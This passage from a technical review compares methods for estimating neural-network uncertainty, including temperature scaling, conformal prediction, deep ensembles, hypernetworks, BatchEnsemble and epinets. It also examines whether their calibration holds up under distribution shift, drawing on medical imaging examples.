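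Another approach trains one network, instead of an ensemble, to output its own epistemic uncertainty. The network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities of heads rather than a single probability, and a wide distribution is meant to signal ignorance. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that the usual losses do not train a network to report this uncertainty accurately.

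A proper scoring rule can teach a network the probability that a coin lands heads because the training data contain heads and tails in about the right proportion. The data contain no comparable target for epistemic uncertainty, because the true probability is a fixed number that nobody observes, and the right amount of uncertainty about it depends on what the learner has seen.

A common loss is the average score of probabilities drawn from the network's output distribution, each compared with the observed label. With the Brier score or NLL, predicting the average probability every time does at least as well as varying around it, so the loss is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point. The best output is then complete certainty that a coin's probability of heads is 0.75, whether the data are 3 heads in 4 tosses or 750 in 1,000.

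Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty, with strength λ, for distributions that are too narrow. Bengs and colleagues simulated the result for a fair coin. The table shows the entropy of the best output distribution, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (complete ignorance).

| Penalty strength λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
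| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

With a penalty, uncertainty falls as the number of tosses grows, but its level depends on λ. A learner with λ = 10 is as uncertain after 100,000 tosses as a learner with λ = 0.1 is after 1,000. Bengs and colleagues prove that too small a λ gives false certainty and that too large a λ leaves the learner uncertain even with unlimited data. They acknowledge that their proofs don't rule out a suitable range in between.

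This argument does not apply directly to deep ensembles, because each member learns only ordinary probabilities and no loss sets how much the members disagree. It is more relevant to hypernetworks such as HyperDM, whose loss has no term that rewards variety. The ELBO avoids the problem through its entropy term, and Bayes' rule fixes that term's weight relative to the data. The prior must still be chosen, and Bengs and colleagues regard that choice as unavoidable for this kind of uncertainty.

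### Recalibrating a single network

Someone persuaded by these objections still needs to know how far to trust a prediction. The simplest alternative is to train the most accurate single network available and correct its probabilities afterwards. Guo and colleagues did this with *temperature scaling*, which applies one temperature T to all the raw scores. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out examples.

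Setting T above 1 makes the network less confident. With raw scores of 4 and 0, T = 2 reduces the probability of the first class from 0.98 to 0.88. The method fits only one number, so a few hundred or a few thousand examples are usually enough, and each prediction still requires only one pass through one network.

With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the predictions by confidence. If the network is more confident about a mistaken diagnosis than about a correct one, it still will be after scaling, and a system that refers the least confident 5% of cases will refer the same ones. Scaling corrects the typical level of confidence but can't identify which individual cases the network has learned too little about. It also relies on the held-out examples being like the later inputs, so a temperature fitted at one hospital may be wrong at another.

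Young's coin example shows a limit of any such correction. A model that predicts 50/50 in region 1 is perfectly calibrated when averaged over many such problems, so recalibration would not change its prediction. No calibration test would show that a single example from region 1 could settle the answer.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives up on a trustworthy probability for each class. It outputs a set of classes and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The most common version works with any trained classifier:

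1. Choose an acceptable error rate δ, such as 10%.
2. Set aside n labelled calibration cases that the classifier did not train on.
3. Give each calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. A high score means that the correct answer was a surprise.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call it q.
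5. For a new case, output every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration cases and δ = 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 15%. A scan with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for bronchitis and 10% for no disease would get the set {pneumonia, bronchitis}.

The guarantee is that the set contains the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof is short. Suppose the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. Its own score, if one knew the correct class, would be equally likely to have any position among the 100 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%, and in that case its correct class is in the set. (Ties between scores can only raise this chance.)

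This argument doesn't depend on any assumption about the classifier, the prior or the shape of the noise. A poor classifier still gets 90% coverage, but its sets will be larger and less useful. Conformal prediction can therefore be applied to an ensemble without interpreting the members' disagreement, and averaging their predictions may give better probabilities and so smaller sets.

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over cases. If 80% of patients are young and their sets contain the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time, sets for the old patients could contain it only 60% of the time and overall coverage would still be 90%. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 99 calibration cases, the long-run coverage for a particular sample typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A set with two diagnoses doesn't show whether the scan is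 ambiguous or the classifier was trained on too few similar scans. The guarantee also doesn't show that doctors decide better with a set than with a probability.

The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging population satisfy this condition. Scans from a new hospital generally don't, nor do next year's scans if the patients or equipment change. In Young's example, all the calibration cases would come from region 0 and the new case from region 1, so the guarantee would not apply to the prediction for which the model has no evidence.

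## Whether cheaply produced weight sets differ enough

Even a sound measure of disagreement is useless if an ensemble's members hardly disagree. Advocates of hypernetworks and similar methods expect one training run to produce weight sets varied enough to replace separately trained networks. Advocates of deep ensembles doubt this, because members that share most of their parameters may compute nearly the same function. The clearest failures of single-run methods come from small networks, and several results with larger networks are more encouraging.

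### Different weights, same function

Comparing weights is a poor way to tell whether two networks differ, because reordering a layer's hidden units changes the list of weights but not the network's output. If two units have incoming weights of 1 and −2 and outgoing weights of 3 and 1, swapping them changes the list from (1, −2, 3, 1) to (−2, 1, 1, 3). The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.13, whereas it would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orderings.

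Generated weights can also vary a great deal in ways that are useless because they barely affect the network's output. *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2018) suggests that a hypernetwork might put most of its variation into a few filters, the pattern detectors of an image network, while giving those filters tiny weights in the next layer.

Fort and colleagues avoided the problem by counting how often two networks choose different labels. Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, compare networks layer by layer. For each network, they tabulate how similar every pair of examples looks at a given layer, then measure how closely the two networks' tables match. Reordering the units does not change the tables. Counting differing labels is still the more direct test of disagreement, because networks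 with similar inner layers can make different predictions.

### Why training a generator removes disagreement

Suppose a hypernetwork generates weight sets θ, and f̄(x) is the mean of their predictions for an input x with label y. The expected squared error is

E[(f_θ(x) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var[f_θ(x)]

The error f_θ − y is the sum of (f̄ − y) and (f_θ − f̄). When it is squared and averaged over the weight sets, the cross term is zero, so the expected loss is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions. If half the weight sets predict 8, half predict 12 and the label is 10, the mean is exactly right but the expected loss is 4. If every weight set predicts 10, the loss is zero. Training on this loss alone therefore drives disagreement on the training examples towards zero. Bengs and colleagues showed that the Brier score and NLL do not reward such disagreement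 either.

The equation does not constrain predictions for inputs outside the training data. Ideally, the members would agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere, but nothing in the loss ensures this. Take the earlier example of a network that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on one example, with inputs (1, 0) and label 3. Suppose a hypernetwork now generates its weights by turning a random number z, with mean 0 and variance 1, into

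w₁ = a₁ + c₁bz

w₂ = a₂ + c₂bz

The expected loss is (a₁ − 3)² + c₁²b². The second input is zero, so w₂ does not affect the loss, but the parameter b scales the noise in both weights. Gradient descent shrinks c₁ and b together, and with small steps b² − c₁² stays constant. If both start at 1, both fall towards zero, and w₂ loses its variation even though no training example constrains it. If b starts at 2 instead, it falls only to 1.73, and w₂ keeps most of its variation. The training data are the same in both cases, so how much disagreement remains depends on the starting values.

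Each member of a deep ensemble also has a loss that ignores the other members. But the members share no parameters, so fitting one to the data does not make the others more like that member.

### Rewarding variety

The equation supports Krueger and colleagues' remark that only the entropy term in their objective encourages spread. Chan and colleagues say that HyperDM's weights do not collapse, although its loss is a plain squared error with no such term. Both claims could be partly right, since weight sets whose predictions agree on the training data may still differ elsewhere. The predictions of HyperDM's members did differ on the metal implants and the hot spot, so some variation remained after training.

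The sine-curve experiment suggests that HyperDM's weight sets differed too little. With 100 training examples, HyperDM predicted poorly, yet its members' mean predictions had a standard deviation of only 0.014, on a curve that runs from −1 to 1. Training the same system with and without an entropy term would show whether the missing term is the cause, but Chan and colleagues do not report that comparison. HyperGAN's weights became less varied without the discriminator that spreads out its codes, which gives some indirect support to Krueger and colleagues.

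Other designs reward variety explicitly. *A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks* (2019) minimises the classification loss, multiplied by a constant λ, minus the entropy of the generated weights. According to the paper, the generator must then produce some weights that are less than optimal. A larger λ favours accuracy over variety, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on the developer's choice. As with any weight comparison, reordered units and cancelled filters can raise the entropy without changing a prediction.

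Smerkous and colleagues instead reward differences between the networks' tables of example similarities. The match between two tables is the cosine of an angle φ. Minimising the cosine directly works badly for nearly identical networks, because its slope, −sin φ, is close to zero at small angles, so the training signal separating them is weak. They therefore replace the cosine with an energy such as 1/φ², which rises steeply as two networks become alike. They also apply the penalty to artificial outliers to teach the networks to differ on unfamiliar inputs. They report better outlier detection for both ensembles and hypernetworks, with no loss of accuracy for the ensembles. But disagreement learned on chosen outliers may not appear on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

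### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble, a popular method, stores several ensemble members in little more space than one. All members share a weight matrix W, and each member multiplies the weight in row a and column b by its own two numbers, r_a and s_b. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1 million weights and 8,000 multipliers. The hypernetwork of Krueger and colleagues restricts its members in a similar way, because it generates only one scaling factor for each unit.

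In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble and dropout, using four members or four dropout passes. They trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 and also tested it on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Disagreement in the table is mutual information, and the AUROC measures how well the confidence of the averaged prediction separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

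| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: ECE | SVHN: AUROC | Disagreement: CIFAR-10 | Disagreement: corrupted | Disagreement: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 0.893 | – | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.884 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.924 | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.888 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

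BatchEnsemble performed about as well as the single network on accuracy, calibration and detection. Its members' predictions for house numbers differed less than a twentieth as much as those from separately trained networks, and less than a tenth as much as those from dropout passes.

In a second experiment, with small networks trained on digits, the BatchEnsemble members almost never predicted different labels, even on pictures of clothing. Their weights had a cosine similarity close to 1. The method's random initial multipliers would give a similarity of about 0.64, so training seems to have removed most of the initial differences. The deep ensemble's members had dissimilar weights, which could be explained just by their units being in a different order, but they also often predicted different labels.

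Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations that separate networks can reach. The proof is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a tiny fraction of the possible weights could still produce very different functions. BatchEnsemble mainly saved memory. When every member saw all the training data, it took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

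These results may not hold for larger networks. BatchEnsemble's developers reported better results with wider networks and three to five times as many passes through the data. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that advantage to network size, but did not repeat their diversity tests at that scale.

### Networks left over from cross-validation

Another common source of ensemble members in medical research is five-fold cross-validation. Researchers split the data into five parts and train five networks, each without one of the parts, to estimate how well the design works on new data. They can then use the five networks as an ensemble without further training. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours in scans, runs five-fold cross-validation by default.

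Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in the Folds* that researchers often mistake an ensemble of cross-validation networks for a deep ensemble. Of ten published papers that claimed to use deep ensembles for this kind of task, seven had used cross-validation networks. These networks differ partly because each is trained without a different fifth of the data. If all the examples of a rare tumour are in one fifth, the network trained without that fifth may disagree with the others, even though the full data set contains the tumour.

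Kirscher and colleagues trained five-member ensembles of both kinds on pelvic MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and photographs of the retina. The Dice score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the experts' outline, so higher is better. Lower is better for calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, and for referral risk, which is the average outline error over a range of referral rates.

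| Images | Ensemble | Dice | Calibration error | Referral risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI | Cross-validation | 0.846 | 0.193 | 0.097 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.852 | 0.167 | 0.093 |
| Abdominal CT | Cross-validation | 0.935 | 0.196 | 0.046 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.936 | 0.183 | 0.044 |
| Retina | Cross-validation | 0.931 | 0.199 | 0.057 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.932 | 0.179 | 0.055 |

The deep ensembles were better calibrated than the cross-validation ensembles on all three data sets. Kirscher and colleagues recommend them for referral too, but the evidence for that is weak, because none of the three differences in referral risk was statistically significant. Each member of the deep ensemble trained on 25% more data than a cross-validation member, which may explain part of the deep ensemble's advantage.

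On the CT and retina images, the cross-validation ensembles produced uncertainty maps that were slightly better at matching where human experts disagreed. So ensemble members can differ for reasons unrelated to what remains uncertain given the full data, and this extra variety may be useful for one purpose and harmful for another.

### When separately trained networks agree

Training networks separately does not guarantee variety either. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested deep ensembles on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as road networks or molecules. The neural networks usually used for graphs repeatedly combine each point's features with those of its neighbours.

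On eight data sets, the ensembles' separately trained members consistently made very similar predictions. In well-known image experiments, an ensemble gave the correct labels about 20% more probability than a single network did. The gain was below 1% for classifying graph data and typically about 5% for predicting quantities. Ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five.

The worst case was predicting traffic speeds on a road network. A five-member ensemble had an NLL of 2.39, barely better than a single network's 2.51. Predicting the same bell curve for every road did better, at 1.37, and a Gaussian process designed for graphs scored 0.98. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere, even far from the roads with known speeds.

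Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to the fact that these networks average over neighbours, which smooths out differences between members. They also derive a limit on how much members can disagree, which depends on the graph's structure. The variety that Fort and colleagues found in image classifiers therefore depends partly on the kind of network, so each new kind needs its own test.

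### Varying the training settings

One remedy is to give the members different hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how heavily to penalise large weights. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, build such an ensemble in stages:

1. Train many networks with randomly chosen settings, 100 in the main experiments.
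2. Select up to K of them one at a time, each time adding the network that most improves the ensemble on held-out data.
3. Retrain each selected setting from K different random starts.
4. Select the final K members from this larger pool in the same way.

With four ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100, this method reached 74.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.049, compared with 72.6% and 0.059 for a deep ensemble. The rate at which members chose different labels, divided by the error rate, was also higher, at 1.32 compared with 1.18. On CIFAR-10 the gains were small, and the ECE was slightly worse. The method takes a lot of compute, since its third stage can require 16 training runs, while a deep ensemble needs four.

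Wenzel and colleagues also propose the hyper-batch ensemble, a version that needs less computation and memory and combines BatchEnsemble with a small hypernetwork that adjusts the shared weights to each member's settings. An entropy term keeps the range of settings from shrinking to a single value. The results depended heavily on the primary network. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, the diversity score was only 0.16, and the ECE of 0.095 was worse than a single network's 0.064. With a much wider network on the same data, the diversity score was 1.00, close to the full version's 1.09, and the ECE was 0.022, compared with 0.062 for a single network.

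This is the best evidence that the failure of small shared networks does not carry over to large ones. It does not fully settle the question about BatchEnsemble, because the hyper-batch version has about twice as many parameters. The members of the plain version also differ more in this study than in the one by Zamyatin and colleagues. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, its diversity score was 0.79, compared with 1.39 for a deep ensemble. But it was no better calibrated than a single network, so the differences between its members did little to correct their overconfidence.

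### Ten members from one hypernetwork

Sacramento, von Oswald and colleagues (2020), in *Economical ensembles with hypernetworks*, use a hypernetwork to share parameters among a fixed number of ensemble members. Each member has its own short code, 654 numbers in total, which the shared hypernetwork turns into nearly all of that member's weights. With ten members, the system has 36.1 million parameters, slightly fewer than the 36.5 million of one ordinary network of the same design, and it trains for the usual number of passes through the data.

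On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 82.6% for a single network to 83.0%, while ten separately trained networks reached 83.6%. The AUROCs below are for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with two kinds of unfamiliar image.

| Method | CIFAR-100 images | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| One network from the hypernetwork | 0.930 | 0.957 |
| Ten members, separate from the start | 0.908 | 0.945 |
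| Ten members, split off late in training | 0.934 | 0.961 |
| Ten separately trained networks | 0.934 | 0.983 |

The method's success depended on when the members were split. When all ten had their own codes from the start, they detected unfamiliar images less well than a single network did. The successful version trained one network first and then made ten slightly different copies of its code.

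Sacramento and colleagues scored the entropy of the averaged prediction, not the disagreement between members, so better detection doesn't show how much the members differ. They also found that accuracy stays high in the region between the codes. The members therefore occupy one basin, whereas Fort and colleagues attribute the variety of deep ensembles to their members being in separate basins. The figures for separately trained networks come from a single run, so small differences from them mean little.

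### Epinets and joint predictions

Some methods avoid generating a full weight set. Sacramento and colleagues mention one of their forerunners, *Hypermodels for Exploration* by Dwaracherla and colleagues (2020), among the hypernetworks that draw weights at random. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, instead attach a small network, an *epinet*, to a large conventional one. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives the combined output as

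f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

Here μ is the large network's prediction, φ(x) is a set of that network's internal features, such as the outputs of its last hidden layer, and σ is the epinet. Each random vector z gives a different prediction and so acts as an ensemble member. Only the small epinet has to run for every z, since the large network's outputs are reused.

The epinet contains a fixed random function like those described earlier for ensembles, which directly addresses collapse. But every member relies on the same features, so if the large network gives a tumour and a harmless shadow identical features, no value of z can separate them.

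Osband and colleagues test their method with *joint predictions*, which assign probabilities to the labels of several inputs at once. Suppose one hidden coin toss decides the labels of two inputs, so they are either both heads or both tails. In one ensemble, both members predict 50/50 for each input. In another, one member gives heads 99% for both inputs and the other gives it 1%. Both ensembles average 50/50 on each input, so no score based on single inputs can distinguish them. For a joint prediction, one multiplies the probabilities within each member before averaging:

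p(y₁, y₂) = (1/M) Σ p(y₁ | x₁, θ_m) p(y₂ | x₂, θ_m)

| | Both heads | Both tails | One of each | NLL, shared toss | Average NLL, separate tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members that agree on 50/50 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Members that disagree | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.71 | 2.66 |

The ensemble whose members disagree gets a better joint score when one toss decides both labels and a worse one when each label has its own toss. The joint score therefore rewards disagreement only when the labels share an unknown, so it is a more direct test than entropy or AUROC. The inputs have to be related, because uncertainty about one photograph usually reveals little about an unrelated one.

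Osband and colleagues report that, by this standard, a conventional network with an epinet outperforms ensembles of hundreds of members with orders of magnitude less computation. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports a similarly large advantage in joint predictions for an epinet trained on ImageNet, with little more computation than the ordinary network needs. These are the strongest claims for any low-computation method. If independent tests confirm them, members do not need separately trained weights to represent what a network has yet to learn, at least where its features are adequate.

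### A decisive comparison

To settle whether the weight sets differ enough, researchers would have to give a hypernetwork, a BatchEnsemble, an epinet and a deep ensemble the same primary network, data and tuning effort. They would compare the methods at equal accuracy and again at equal training compute. For each method, they would count how often members choose different labels and score joint predictions on groups of related inputs, including some from a region withheld from the training data.

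They would also train several hypernetworks from different starting weights. If one hypernetwork covers the plausible functions, two weight sets from the same hypernetwork should disagree about as much as two from different ones. If they disagree much less, each hypernetwork produces only a narrow range of functions, and drawing a thousand more weight sets from it would not help. HyperDM's comparison with ten separately trained models comes closest to this design, but it barely tested disagreement.

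## Whether calibration survives distribution shift

A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier will use it with its own patients and machines, so it needs to know whether predictions made with 90% confidence will still be right 90% of the time there. In most published tests, confidence becomes less reliable as the data differ more from the training data. Ensembles usually lose less calibration than single networks, but in a 2026 test on cloudy satellite images, small ensembles removed only about a tenth of the calibration error.

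### Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

Most networks contain an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that such networks almost always make confident predictions far from their training data. The argument relies on the fact, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sets out, that a ReLU network is a patchwork of linear functions. In outline:

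1. Each ReLU is either on, passing its number along, or off. As long as none of them switches, every raw score is a linear function of the input.
2. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so the input space has finitely many such regions.
3. Multiply an input by a larger and larger number α, so that it moves away from the data in a straight line. After some point, it stays in one region forever.
4. In that region, the gap between the highest raw score and the others grows in proportion to α, unless two classes happen to have exactly the same slope.
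5. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

If the gap between two classes' logits is 0.4α, the network is 60% confident at α = 1, 98% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20, although nothing about the distant input justifies the extra confidence.

Far from the training data, each member of an ensemble also gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the ensemble is suitably uncertain only if its members predict different classes.

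Images can't move arbitrarily far from the data, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. For such inputs, Hein and colleagues propose training the network to have low confidence away from the data. Their method searches near each artificial outlier for the input with the highest confidence and trains the network to lower its confidence there. They report much lower confidence far from the data, with about the same test error on the original task.

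Confidence estimates can also be wrong on inputs that resemble the training data. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a small mark on each image. The mark helps to predict pneumonia, so a network can lower its training loss by relying on it. At another hospital, where every machine prints the mark, that network will predict pneumonia far too often. The same shortcut lowers the training loss of every ensemble member trained on those scans, so the members can easily make the same error.

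Recalibration doesn't solve these problems if developers can fit it only on familiar data. Networks are often overconfident even on familiar data. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that calibration error reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Temperature scaling can correct this on familiar data. Suppose a two-class network gives every familiar scan 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right. A temperature of 1.34 lowers its confidence to 90%. If its raw confidence on scans from a new machine is 90% and its accuracy is 60%, the same temperature lowers its confidence only to 84%, which is still 24 percentage points above its accuracy.

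Some inputs belong to a class for which the network has no output, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier, or a scan of a tumour given to a classifier whose only outputs are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". No output is correct for these inputs, so the test is whether the network's confidence falls.

### The benchmark that made ensembles the standard

By 2019, researchers had many methods for estimating uncertainty but had mostly tested them on data similar to the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared seven of them on images, text and online advertising records under increasing distribution shift.

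| Training data | Network | Shifted inputs | Entirely different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Small convolutional network | Rotated or moved digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 16 kinds of corruption, 5 levels each | House numbers |
| ImageNet | 50-layer ResNet | The same 80 combinations | – |
| Posts from 10 newsgroups | LSTM, a network for sequences | Posts from 10 other newsgroups | Sentences from another collection |
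| 37 million advertising records | Three hidden layers | Randomly replaced categories | – |

Ovadia and colleagues tested a plain network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten separately trained networks, and a variational network with a Gaussian distribution over each weight. They also tested versions of dropout and the variational method applied only to the last layer. They tuned every method's hyperparameters automatically, except on ImageNet.

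Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all the methods had similarly low ECE when the corruption was mild, and the ensembles had the lowest when it was severe. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images, but its ECE rose steeply with the corruption. It still did better than the plain network on corrupted images, but had a worse Brier score on the advertising data.

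The ensembles did best on most measures and data sets. Most of their advantage came from the first five members, though adding more, up to 50, still helped. On the advertising data, however, dropout had a better Brier score once the researchers had replaced more than 60% of the categories. On MNIST, the variational network was the least accurate on clean digits but did best by a wide margin under strong shift. This method was hard to train on ImageNet and text. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that rankings on MNIST are a poor guide to rankings elsewhere, which is a problem for the hypernetwork studies that rely on digits.

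The last-layer methods also did badly, performing worse than the plain network on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and on images of house numbers, even though they were meant to add uncertainty. This matters for any method whose members share most of a network, because the shared layers may give every member the same misleading representation of an unfamiliar input.

Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble's greater size explained its advantage. They doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, which roughly quadruples the weights in most layers. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium or severe shift. Abe and colleagues did find that a single larger network can match an ensemble under shift, but they chose larger networks that were as accurate as the ensemble on familiar data, which Ovadia and colleagues did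 not do.

Results on entirely different inputs did not always match the calibration results. Most of the networks trained on digits were highly confident about letters. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy on house numbers, even though it was poorly calibrated on severely corrupted images. On text, only the ensembles consistently had higher entropy on posts from the unfamiliar newsgroups.

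One of the researchers, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, helped introduce deep ensembles, so this wasn't an independent test of the method. But the automatic tuning makes it fairer than most comparisons by a method's developers. Ensembles also did best on a genomics problem, though Ovadia and colleagues still saw "significant room for improvement".

### When a more faithful posterior does worse

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a better approximation to the Bayesian average did worse under shift. This counts against the explanation that averaging several networks helps under shift because it approximates the Bayesian average. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws weight sets from the posterior itself. In an earlier experiment with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the resulting Bayesian average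 had been more than five percentage points more accurate than one conventionally trained network on clean images. On heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

Izmailov and colleagues then used smaller architectures to compare Bayesian averages with a single network and a ten-member deep ensemble. On foggy or brightened MNIST digits, one of the Bayesian averages did no better than guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%. On house numbers, the convolutional Bayesian networks trailed both the ensemble and the single network by nearly 20 percentage points.

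The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image, so their value is always zero. The network multiplies each corner pixel by a weight, but the product is zero whatever the weight is, so the training data contain no information about that weight. By Bayes' rule, its posterior is the same as its prior, and each network drawn from the posterior has a random weight there. When fog brightens the corner, each network multiplies the new brightness by its random weight and passes the result to the next layer.

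A conventionally trained network avoids this if its training penalises large weights. The data don't affect the corner weight, so the penalty shrinks it to zero and the corner has no effect on the network's output.

With ReLU, the random contributions do not cancel out in the Bayesian average over networks, as they would in a linear model. Suppose the corner weight w has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the pixel's brightness is x. The average of w·x is zero, but a ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its average output is about 0.4x. The averaged prediction therefore changes with the brightness of a pixel that has nothing to do with the digit.

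The same problem arises when two pixels always have equal brightness in the training images. Their combined effect then depends only on the sum of their weights, so the difference between the weights stays random, and noise that makes the pixels differ affects the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues prove that this happens in any direction in which the training inputs never vary. In convolutional networks, the condition applies to the small patches that the first layer processes instead of the whole image.

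The theory predicts that random noise should do more harm than rotating or moving a digit, because noise changes the image in directions that the training data never covered, while rotation and movement mostly don't. Noise was among the worst corruptions for the Bayesian networks, and they did comparatively well on rotated and moved digits. In a more direct test, Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which the training digits vary least. The conventional network was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. When the noise followed the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

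As a remedy, the researchers proposed a prior that gives the first layer's weights little variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles in many tests, although they still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast.

Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson had argued a year earlier that deep ensembles work well because they approximate the Bayesian average. Their later results are hard to reconcile with that explanation under distribution shift. An ensemble averages several conventional solutions that each ignore input directions that never varied in training, and this departure from the posterior makes it robust to noise.

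A penalty on large weights protects an ensemble's accuracy from meaningless changes in the input, but it can also remove the members' disagreement about meaningful ones. In the earlier example, the members predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and disagree about the input (1, 2) because training leaves w₂ at its random starting value. With the penalty, training sets w₂ to zero in every member, so they all predict 3. That is the right response if the second input is just noise. If it is a sign of disease that never appeared in the training scans, all the members will miss it without disagreeing, and the user will get no warning.

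These experiments measured accuracy rather than calibration, and a network that is right 44% of the time could still be perfectly calibrated if it gave 44% confidence. The sampling method is also so slow that the new experiments used only small networks. Still, the results show that approximating the posterior more closely doesn't by itself make a method robust. Several cruder Bayesian approximations, including dropout and variational networks, perform better under shift than the more faithful sampling method.

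### Realistic shifts and the order of recalibration

Researchers can control the strength of artificial fog and blur, but real shifts often involve several changes at once. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts. The images included mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples with different staining, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from different sources, wildlife pictures from new locations, and drawings in place of photographs.

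Researchers built ensembles from three randomly chosen models, which could have different designs. These aren't deep ensembles in the strict sense, since some of their variety comes from differences in design. Under distribution shift, the ensembles were better calibrated than their individual members, whichever recalibration method the researchers used.

Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member and then averaging the predictions gave a lower ECE on shifted data than averaging first and fitting one temperature to the result. On familiar data, averaging first gave the lower ECE on five of the eight tasks.

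A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence. An ensemble's highest probability can't exceed the average of its members' highest probabilities, but the ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. If the members are well calibrated, the ensemble will therefore tend to be underconfident on familiar data. Suppose it is 75% confident and 83% accurate on that data. If a shift lowers its confidence to 72% and its accuracy to 70%, it is only two points overconfident, because it started out underconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging would raise its confidence on familiar data to 83%, but would also raise its confidence on shifted data to about 80%, ten points too high. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging therefore leaves a margin of caution, though it doesn't make the ensemble better at recognising a shift.

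Roschewitz and colleagues found another such trade-off in single models. Adding photographs of textures unrelated to the tasks to the calibration data, about one for every ten familiar images, gave the best calibration under shift. But it often worsened calibration on familiar data, and often worsened the calibration of ensembles on both familiar and shifted data. The best results overall came from ensembles of models that had started from large pretrained networks, with each member given its own temperature before the predictions were averaged.

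### When recalibration does harm

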